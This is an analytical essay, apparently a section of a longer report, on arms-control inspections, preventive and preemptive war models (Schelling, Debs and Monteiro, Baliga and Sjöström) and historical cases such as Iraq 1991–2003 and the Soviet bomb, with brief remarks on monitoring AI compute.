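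The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, which were technically possible, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War and believed the supervision worked.

Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about their defenses in the Philippines.

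These cases support the claim that governments weigh detection against secrecy, but Britain's fears do not match the model exactly. Britain worried partly that France, which it had promised to defend against Germany, would see that the promise was worth little. Inspections could therefore harm Britain even if the inspecting state did not want to attack it.

### The superpowers

American and Soviet officials recognized the tradeoff early in the Cold War. A 1951 estimate by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared what each side would learn from inspections and noted that stricter inspections would expose more of both sides' secrets. According to documents that Coe and Vaynman collected, US analysts concluded in 1963 that the Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly for military reasons, because access to its territory "might yield additional target information" and make it easier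 to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. By 1972 the superpowers had agreed to limit missile launchers, with no inspections. They limited launchers because American satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

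But the two negotiations differed in other ways. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) shows that the missiles had also changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets were larger and still launched from well-known sites. The agreement may therefore owe as much to this change as to better satellites.

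The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is stronger evidence that how inspections are designed can ease the tradeoff. It banned missiles small enough to move by truck at night, so satellites could easily miss them. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realized it could not accept them itself. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal factory.

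The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 at the same plant, which made monitoring particularly difficult. The missiles' first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister. The Soviet side later complained that the images were a few centimeters larger than agreed.

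Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk. In 1986 the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how disorganized Soviet forces in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment.

The tradeoff's severity is hard to judge before negotiations end because it depends partly on what leaders believe. Researchers who rely on negotiators' statements may also be too quick to call it severe whenever talks failed. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study, including Iraq's weapons programs and its resistance to inspectors, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

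### Technologies with both civil and military uses

Almost every military technology also has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features determine how hard such a technology is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. D needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and the same monitoring reveals more about everything else T has when integration is high.

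| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Fewest obstacles, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States may accept intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" in which agreements usually fail, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe test this on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because their uses changed over time. Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only major agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

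Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit them, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about other American space systems.

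Nuclear plants are also hard to classify, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are fairly separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so give them less reason to attack.

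Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Distinguishing military systems from civilian ones would require access to their inner workings, which could also expose other military and commercial secrets. They suggest that states agree on rules about behavior instead, although states might then detect a violation only after it had done damage.

Their data cannot test this prediction for compute because the dataset leaves out manufacturing methods and components such as microprocessors. They acknowledge that including such technologies would make the dead zone look even larger, but only because states have had little reason to limit them. Counting a state's chips may also be easier than checking how it uses them.

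### When rivals accept intrusive monitoring

States have signed about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and the monitoring ranges from simple self-reporting to inspectors living beside a missile factory. In the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman attributes much of this variation to how sure states are of their rivals' incentives to cheat. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest in one state can make a rival government less sure of its earlier judgment of those incentives, even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

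Suppose D would gain 0.25 from an unmonitored agreement if T complied but lose 0.4 if T cheated. Intrusive monitoring would reduce the gain to 0.20 and the loss to 0.1. D's expected results would then be:

| Chance that T will cheat | Without monitoring | With intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +0.185 | +0.17 |
| 50 percent | −0.075 | +0.05 |
| 90 percent | −0.335 | −0.07 |

When D is almost sure that T will cheat, D does best to refuse any agreement. If events in T's country make compliance and cheating seem equally likely, D has reason to accept an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". When D is confident that T will comply, an informal understanding may be enough. If D becomes less confident, it may "hedge" by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring.

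Vaynman's main example of how doubt can help is the INF Treaty. American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders were serious about cooperating, while Soviet advisers were trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections meant for President Reagan.

Political upheaval in T therefore need not make preventive war more likely. But Vaynman finds that upheaval makes agreements more likely only on average, and it does not remove the military risks of inspections. If inspectors would learn too much about how to defeat T, T would still have reason to keep them out.

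### A declaration that makes an attack cheaper

Debs and Monteiro do not consider declarations that help an attacker, but their formulas can show what one might do. Suppose, as in the baseline example, that E = 0.4, k = 0.1 and T's war payoff is 0.3. D does not know where T's facilities are, so a war would be long and leave D with only 0.2. The cost of preventive war is then c = 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. This is more than E, so T arms and D tolerates it.

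Now suppose that T declares the locations of its facilities. D could destroy them with fewer losses, so its war payoff rises to 0.4 and c falls to 0.3. D would now attack if it knew that T was arming. But a list of locations does not show what happens inside, so signal quality, ps, might stay at 0.5. The probability of war would then be

1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71.

If the same declaration also raised ps to 0.75 or more, which is enough to deter T in the baseline example, T would not arm and D would have no reason to attack. The three outcomes are:

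| | c | ps | T arms | Probability of war | T's total | D's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration | 0.5 | 0.5 | Always | 0 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Locations only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 86 percent of the time | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Locations and better detection | 0.3 | 0.75 or higher | Never | 0 | 0.54 | 1.26 |

Better detection alone would not have deterred T, because D cannot credibly threaten to attack while c is 0.5. Lowering c, D's losses from attacking, makes the threat credible. A credible threat keeps the peace if detection is good enough, but can lead to war if it is not. Raising ps only to 0.70 would barely help, since the probability of war would still be 0.70.

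The example assumes that the declared facilities are the ones D would need to destroy. If T were arming somewhere else, the list would help D less, and an attack might fail.

T loses 0.30 by declaring in either case, so it would want something in return. If the declaration improves detection enough to deter T, D gains 0.40 and could compensate T in full. If it reveals only locations, D gains 0.10 and would not pay T enough to declare them.

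## The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A list of T's facilities makes it easier for D to attack. T knows this, and may consider striking first for fear that D will. This fear can arise even if neither state expects the balance of power to change, because it is enough that each would rather move first than let the other do so.

In the baseline example, T would get 0.3 from a war and D would get 0.5. If neither state is growing, E is zero and D has no reason for preventive war. But if attacking first adds 0.15 to a state's war payoff and takes the same amount from its rival, T could get 0.45 by moving first and D could get 0.65. These add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole prize, so any division leaves at least one state tempted to attack. A war would still waste 0.2. Preventive war requires a shift in power larger than the cost of war, c, but this war requires only that the combined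 first-strike advantage be larger than c, so slower growth by T would not prevent it.

War may also break out when both states prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, if each is afraid enough of the other.

### Does fear feed on itself?

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He asked whether two rational players could be harmed by their expectations about each other. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

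Schelling's example is a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling asked whether such reasoning could turn two small temptations to attack into a large one.

He first considered giving each layer of suspicion its own probability: that the rival wants to attack, that the rival thinks we want to attack, and so on. This did not work because nothing connected one layer to the next, so every probability was a separate guess.

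He then tried a game in which each state values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each state also has some probability, P, of attacking when it should not, perhaps because of an accident or an irrational leader. Both states know these probabilities.

If P is 20 percent for both, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.40, so both choose peace. If P is 80 percent for both, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. The turning point is 50 percent. If only one state's P is above 50 percent, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first foresees this and attacks too.

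In this game, therefore, the two sides' fear of each other does not gradually raise the risk of attack. That risk stays at P below the turning point, however long each side thinks about what the other is thinking, and war is certain above it. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the two states take turns.

The game also shows how a state can gain by giving up its ability to surprise its rival. Suppose T has a 60 percent chance of attacking when it should not and D has a 20 percent chance. D gets 0.20 by attacking and 0.12 by waiting if T chooses peace, so D attacks. T expects this and attacks too, which leaves both with 0. If T could see that D was unable to surprise it, D would get 0.08 by waiting and nothing by attacking, so both would choose peace. D might therefore benefit from buying T a better warning system. Schelling compares D to a business partner who buys the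 other partner a padlock for their shared vault because otherwise they could not do business.

### False alarms

Fear can compound if it makes a state more likely to attack by mistake. Suppose each state's chance of attacking is 5 percent plus half of the other's chance. Both then settle at 10 percent. If each instead added nine tenths of the other's chance, they would settle at 50 percent. If each added all of it, the risk would keep rising until war was certain. Schelling's test for stability is whether the product of the fractions the two states add is less than 1.

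Schelling showed that rational governments, and not only a frightened homeowner who calculates nothing, could behave like this if they relied on imperfect warning systems. A system can miss a real attack, or it can register a seagull as a bomber and provoke an attack by mistake. Reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. When D becomes more afraid of T, it makes sense for D to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. T then has more to fear and does the same, so the risk of war rises even though neither government has decided to start one.

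This is partly offset because a mistaken attack on an alert T would hurt D more than an attack that caught T by surprise. If T's warning system becomes more reliable, D therefore has some reason to make its own less sensitive.

Both states would usually be safer if they agreed to react less quickly, because each ignores the danger that its own false alarms create for the other. But such an agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors who could count radars still could not see how long officers would wait for better evidence in an emergency.

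The danger was real when Schelling wrote. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the idea of nuclear stability, describes how the US Strategic Air Command began placing up to a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert in 1957. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", bombers would take off on an early warning and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. In April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether Soviet leaders might mistake these flights for a real attack and launch their own. That month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets might meet over the Arctic after a false alarm and each conclude that the other side had started a war.

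Wilson argues that Schelling's second model owed more to his training as a Keynesian economist than to game theory. In the 1940s Schelling had used the same mathematics to test whether an economy would return to equilibrium after a shock. He never acknowledged the connection, but the similarities in method and wording are strong evidence for it. The mathematics gives the conditions under which mutual fear would be stable or explosive, but it could not show which conditions held for the superpowers, because nobody had measured how strongly each reacted to the other.

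### When fear justifies a first strike

A simpler calculation shows how much fear it takes to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if its rival strikes first, and 40 if it strikes first itself, whether or not the rival was really about to attack. If the state puts the chance of an attack at p, it expects to lose 100p by waiting, so it should strike once p is above 0.4.

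Anything that makes the state's forces harder to destroy raises this cutoff. If the state would lose only 50 in a surprise attack, it should wait unless p is above 0.8. The cutoff also depends on what each side knows about the other's forces:

| Situation | Loss from striking first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| The state's own forces are harder to destroy | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
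| Both sides' forces are harder to destroy | 60 | 50 | Never strikes |
| D learns where T's forces are: D's position | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| D learns where T's forces are: T's position | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, the same disclosure makes both states quicker to attack, because D can strike more effectively and T has more to lose by waiting. A declaration of compute would have this effect only if data centers, like missiles, were worth destroying at the start of a war.

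### How a few hostile governments can frighten the rest

In Schelling's first game, each state knows exactly how tempted the other is to attack. Fear can spread much further if they don't know this. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two states that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every kind of government would prefer that neither did, but a few kinds would arm no matter what. Baliga and Sjöström note that the same reasoning can apply to starting a war.

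Suppose every government would lose 100 if it suffered a surprise attack, but governments differ in how much they would lose by striking first. One percent would strike regardless. For the other 99 percent, the loss from striking first is spread evenly between 0 and 80. Each government knows its own loss from striking first and how these losses are distributed, but not its rival's loss.

Every government knows there is at least a 1 percent chance that its rival will attack. That is enough to make a government strike if it would lose less than 1 by doing so. These governments raise the chance of attack to 2.2 percent, so governments that would lose up to 2.2 strike too. The chance then rises to 3.8 percent, then 5.7, passing 50 percent after 11 rounds of this reasoning and reaching 100 percent after 15. Every government attacks, although 99 percent would have preferred peace. Real governments,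 or people in laboratory games, may not think this many steps ahead.

Fear spreads this way only if there are enough governments at every level of temptation. If the peaceful 99 percent would each lose between 30 and 50 by striking first, a 1 percent chance of attack would not make any of them strike. Peace would then be possible, though not guaranteed, because a government that was sure of an attack would still strike first. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when hostile governments are very rare, fear is certain to spread to everyone only if, for every loss L, the share of governments that would lose no more than L by striking first is at least L divided by the loss from holding back while the rival strikes.

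Forces that are harder to destroy can stop the fear of attack from escalating. If a surprise attack would cause a loss of 50 rather than 100, and everything else in the example stayed the same, the chance of attack would rise from 1 percent to only 2.6 percent. Even governments that were initially certain of an attack would reason their way down to an estimate of 2.6 percent.

Knowing one government's true preferences can also make peace possible, because fear spreads only when there is doubt on both sides. But a count of weapons would not reveal those preferences, and it could even start the spread of fear by suggesting that one side has a preventive motive. If T thinks there is a small chance that D will attack to stop its growth, T has a reason to strike first, and D then has a reason to fear T. A preemptive war could follow even if D would have accepted T's growth.

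*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) reaches a similar result without any hostile governments. In its model, two states receive slightly different evidence about how much peace is worth. Each state can have a predatory motive, which is what it gains by attacking a peaceful rival, and a preemptive motive, which is what it saves by not letting an aggressive rival strike first. If both states know exactly how much peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither has a predatory motive. With even slight uncertainty, peace can last only if the amount each state would lose by attacking a peaceful rival is greater than the amount it would save by preempting an aggressive one.

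In the baseline of the cutoff example, peace is better than striking by 40, but preempting reduces the loss from an attack by 100 − 40 = 60. Because 60 is more than 40, peace breaks down. If the loss from a surprise attack is only 50, preempting reduces it by just 10, and peace survives. In this example, the rule means that peace survives only if the cutoff is above one half. A government on the edge of attacking knows that its rival has seen nearly the same evidence, so it has to treat the rival as about equally likely to attack or hold back.

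More destructive weapons may make war more or less likely. Suppose new weapons raise the loss from striking first from 40 to 60 and the loss from being struck first from 100 to 180. The cutoff falls from 0.40 to 0.33, so peace becomes more fragile. If nuclear weapons instead raise the losses to 900 and 1,000, the cutoff rises to 0.90 and peace becomes more secure. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this difference to explain why nuclear weapons may have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little reason to fear an attack and the weaker side would gain little by striking first. However, the weaker side still needs enough weapons to inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

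According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), a state that expects aggression becomes more aggressive itself if the losses from war are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise it becomes more cautious, and the spiral of mutual fear does not start.

### When talking helps

Announcements achieve nothing in Fearon's bargaining model, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model they can help when many governments mainly want to avoid being caught unprepared. Each government can send a friendly or hostile message before deciding whether to arm. "Very tough" governments always arm, "normal" ones arm only if they are almost sure that the other side will, and "fairly tough" ones want to do whatever the other side does.

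In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, only the fairly tough governments send hostile messages. If both messages are hostile, each side therefore learns that the other is not determined to arm, and neither arms. When the messages differ, both sides arm. If both are friendly, normal governments do not arm, although they occasionally face a very tough government pretending to be normal. As long as very tough governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from 100 percent to almost zero.

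The fairly tough governments accept a higher risk that the rival will arm because a hostile message lets them know what the rival will do. This arrangement is delicate, and real diplomats might not find it. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that talking does not help if the first-strike advantage is so large that a state would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. Talking also cannot fix an unreliable warning system.

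### Protecting the forces that would strike back

If fear of losing its forces makes a state attack, the obvious remedy is to make those forces hard to destroy. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst, had spent years studying how to do this for American bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argues that a state deters an attack by being able to strike back with whatever survives the enemy's first strike. He therefore rejects the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides automatically prevent war.

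A journalist had argued that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Spreading bombers among more bases would not solve the problem cheaply. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it.

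American bases overseas were even more exposed. The Soviet Union could hit them with 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver at intercontinental range, and with less warning. Wohlstetter was especially worried about new American missiles in Europe. They might not survive to retaliate, but they could destroy poorly protected Soviet forces in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union might therefore take them as a sign that the United States intended to strike first. Wohlstetter compared a situation in which each side could disarm the other to a gun duel in a Western, where letting the other man shoot first would be extremely risky.

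A retaliatory force has to survive an attack, but it also has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses and destroy its targets. Submarines are hard to find but hard to communicate with, especially if an attack has destroyed the command centers. Missiles on trucks are harder to hit, but dispersing control of them raises the risk of accidents. A measure that reduces fear of surprise attack can therefore increase the risk of an unauthorized or accidental attack.

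Schelling concluded that each side should want its rival's retaliatory forces to be safe too. If the Soviet Union did not fear losing its missiles in an American attack, it would have less reason to strike first in a crisis. He therefore suggested that missile submarines on both sides might be reassuring, and that the US Navy should look for ways to detect them while hoping that no such way existed. By the same reasoning, the least provocative weapons were those that could kill civilians but not destroy missiles, which meant that this kind of safety depended on leaving both populations exposed.

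In separate work on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a stronger country becomes more tempted to attack if it alone acquires them, because its victim can do less damage in return. Shielding a whole country may therefore increase its incentive to attack, whereas shielding the missiles it would use to retaliate reduces its rival's incentive to attack.

Wilson shows that the ideas of stability and protected retaliatory forces had separate origins, although later strategists often treated them as the same idea. Schelling wrote his paper in London in early 1958, apparently without knowing about RAND's work on protecting bombers. Wohlstetter began to write about stability only after Schelling's paper circulated at RAND that spring. By December Schelling was arguing that the balance was stable when neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

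The two ideas came together as RAND prepared for an international conference on surprise attack. In July 1958 the Soviet Union accepted President Eisenhower's proposal for a meeting of experts on the subject, and they met in Geneva that autumn. RAND supplied background papers and some of the American delegates, and Wohlstetter helped direct its work. The conference ended without an agreement.

Wilson concludes that strategists adopted the language of stability to justify policies they already favored. That is a good reason not to treat the link as a proven law of deterrence, but it doesn't make the link wrong. The cutoff example supports it, and so does the warning model, in which a state that can survive a first strike can wait for better evidence.

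### Why disarmament and inspection can help or harm

Reducing weapons does not necessarily reduce the advantage of striking first. Schelling gives an example in which a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The attacker fires all its missiles at once:

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacking missiles per target |
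|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

If a treaty limited each side to 800 missiles, a cheater would have to hide at least 1,600 more to disarm the other side. If the limit were 200, hiding a few might be enough. Schelling did not think this was a strong argument for an arms race, because the example leaves out too much. For instance, it assumes that each missile can destroy only one target. If each missile carried several warheads, larger equal forces could make a first strike easier. But the example shows why the number of weapons is a poor measure of safety and why smaller forces may need stricter monitoring.

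Inspection can also help an attacker as well as a defender. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005), first published in 1960, Schelling notes that a reconnaissance satellite could warn a defender of an attack or show an attacker where to aim. Improving technology can change which use matters more. Inspectors may also reveal moments of weakness. High winds once immobilized a large part of the American B-36 bomber force, then the country's main means of retaliation. A rival would have gained little from knowing only that such things happened, but with inspectors on the scene it would have known exactly when to attack.

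A state that receives a warning of attack faces a difficult choice, even if the warning is correct. If it responds by attacking and the warning is false, it will start a war. It can instead put more bombers in the air to show that it is ready, but they have to land eventually, and the rival could wait until they do. Schelling suggested using the few days before they have to land to negotiate emergency limits that would let both sides stand down.

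Such negotiations would depend on a kind of transparency that ordinary inspections may not provide. Inspectors usually look for signs of cheating and are reassured when they find none, but in a crisis caused by a false alarm, an innocent state needs to prove quickly that it is not attacking. If two bomber fleets were approaching each other over the Arctic, neither could safely turn back unless it could see the other doing the same. Schelling therefore recommended giving inspection systems more staff and better communications than their normal duties required. Inspectors sent to monitor a nuclear test ban, for example, could then also help verify a mutual withdrawal.

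## What history, statistics and experiments show

The 2003 American invasion of Iraq is the best-known candidate for a mistaken preventive war. The United States invaded to stop weapons programs that Iraq had already suspended. Scholars disagree about why nobody corrected the mistake in time, and therefore about whether more openness would have prevented the war.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the war and had come very close to building a nuclear one. It suspended the programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once the UN lifted its economic sanctions. It kept obstructing the inspectors, who left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors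 returned in November 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003.

Debs and Monteiro see the invasion as a rational response to poor information. Both governments expected weapons of mass destruction to make Iraq much stronger, so E was large. American forces had easily beaten the Iraqi army in 1991, which made c look small. The United States also had good reason to think it could miss a weapons program, because Iraq had hidden how advanced its nuclear work was before the Gulf War and had concealed most of its biological program for years afterward. The truth came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

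In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at hiding things that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. D reasons in much the same way when it attacks on suspicion in the model, but D knows it is guessing, whereas the October 2002 intelligence estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq's programs were continuing.

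In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake argues that the theory leaves out the most important factor, biased thinking within the two governments. He attributes the main failures of information to this bias rather than to either side's success in misleading the other. If he is right, better evidence might not have helped, because American leaders would have explained it away.

The last months before the invasion are a partial test of the two accounts. Inspectors had wider access than before, including to presidential palaces. In early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. This fits Lake's account well but does not refute Debs and Monteiro, who argue that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no programs. A few months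 of searching could hardly rule out a small biological program and could not stop Iraq from starting again later.

Coe and Vaynman reply that inspections could have satisfied the United States if they had been permanent and intrusive enough. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and established the truth at modest cost despite an insurgency. The comparison is not entirely fair, because after Saddam's fall the group could question captured officials and read government files much more freely than inspectors could have while he was in power.

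In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq kept the inspectors out because their work threatened Saddam's survival. The United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam.

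Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account. In them, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The pattern of obstruction also supports it, since almost all the inspections Iraq blocked involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar sites. A government that only wanted to keep its enemies guessing about its weapons would have had less reason to guard these places so closely. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts suggested Iraq might be worried about the regime's security.

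This explains why Saddam wanted the inspectors out, but not why he thought he could risk it after losing so badly in 1991. Schram argues that he expected another limited bombing like the one in 1998. One adviser told him that the Americans would use air strikes rather than send troops because of their experience in Somalia. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. He said he had worried more that inspections would reveal Iraq's weaknesses to Iran.

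Coe and Vaynman think that investigators after the war gave too much weight to Iran. Saddam had reasons to shape his story for his captors, so the recordings from before the war are better evidence. They support both the fear of a coup and the expectation of air strikes. These explanations are compatible, because fear of a coup explains why Saddam wanted secrecy, and air strikes were the punishment he expected for it. Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done without the 1998 bombing.

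The accounts differ on what might have prevented the war. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that better detection would have made war less likely. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Iraq would have accepted better detection only if the inspectors learned nothing that could help Saddam's enemies. Schram's argument implies that a more credible threat of invasion might have persuaded Iraq to open up without any change in the inspections. On Lake's view, even full access might not have prevented the war.

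### The Soviet bomb from 1945 to 1949

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union was building a nuclear weapon, and the United States did not attack it. American officials knew that the Soviets wanted the bomb, but not where all the important facilities were or how far the work had progressed. American spy planes began flying deep into Soviet territory only in 1956. Until then, military planners relied partly on photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War.

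The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, so an attack on the Soviet nuclear program would have had a good chance of missing something important. It could also have started a war with the largest army in Europe. In the models, this means that the probability of success, s, was low and the cost of war, c, was high. Either could explain why the United States tolerated a program it knew about.

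*Historical Trends on Preemption* instead concludes that proposals for preventive war never got a serious hearing, probably because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. That explanation is hard to test because an attack also looked unattractive for military reasons. By 1963 and 1964, American satellites had photographed Chinese nuclear sites, and officials studied whether to attack them but decided against it. Being able to find the targets may have helped put an attack on the agenda, but it was not enough to cause one.

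American intelligence also misjudged the timing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Three weeks later, before analysts had finished interpreting the fallout, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first test. A government that believes its rival's first bomb is several years away has less reason to act immediately.

If the Soviet Union had published an honest account of its program in 1948, with a list of sites, the United States would have learned that it had about a year left and where to strike. Secrecy may therefore have protected the Soviet Union, as it protects T in the earlier example of a declaration that reveals only locations. This judgment is counterfactual, however, and the risk of a long war in Europe might have restrained the United States anyway.

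### Which nuclear programs states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in a larger set of cases, collecting every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Such attacks are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

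Fuhrmann and Kreps find that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation reliably deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was one warning sign, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006 in the statistical model. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence is clearly associated with a higher risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) obtained the same estimate from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation.

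The study combines attacks with plans that leaders discussed and then dropped, but the factors that lead a government to consider an attack may differ from those that lead it to go ahead. The cases also include attacks during wars that had already begun, when bombing one more target adds little to the burden of fighting. These wartime attacks are weaker evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war over a rival's program.

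The findings suggest that T's relationship with D matters as well as T's capabilities. If D has recently fought T and expects to fight it again, a full inventory of T's facilities would do little to reassure D. But the findings do not directly test the effect of disclosure. A direct test would compare how much potential attackers knew about different programs before deciding whether to attack.

### Why cases of war can mislead

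Any study of attacks on weapons programs leaves out the states that never started a program because they expected an attack. This is a serious problem for testing Debs and Monteiro's theory, because when transparency works, researchers have no program or war to record.

Suppose that D can see every program in one group of 60 disputes and only half of the programs in another. The other numbers match the baseline example, except that one T in ten will build no matter what D threatens. In the first group, 6 states build and D attacks all of them. The second group has the same outcomes as the 60 hypothetical disputes described earlier, because the states that D can influence adjust how often they build until the total number of states that build is the same.

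| | D sees every program | D sees half of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 60 | 60 |
| States that start a program | 6 | 40 |
| Programs that D attacks | 6 (100 percent) | 30 (75 percent) |
| Mistaken wars | 0 | 10 |
| Disputes that end in war | 6 (10 percent) | 40 (67 percent) |

A researcher who studied only the programs would find that D attacked all of the visible ones but only 75 percent of those in the other group. Transparency would seem to increase the risk of war, although it had reduced that risk from 67 to 10 percent. To see the reduction, the researcher would also have to count the 54 states in the transparent group that built nothing.

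Case studies have the same weakness. Levy notes that preventive logic appears in historians' accounts of many decisions for war, but a fear of decline that does not lead to war is much easier to overlook. The Soviet case helps because the United States did not attack, but it still involves a state that chose to build. The most useful cases for testing deterrence would be states that considered a program but gave up the idea because they concluded that a rival would discover it. Their governments may have left few records of the decision.

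### Expected shifts in power

Researchers can reduce this problem by studying pairs of states whether or not they fought. To test the preventive motive, they also need to know what leaders expected, which measures of present strength do not show. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

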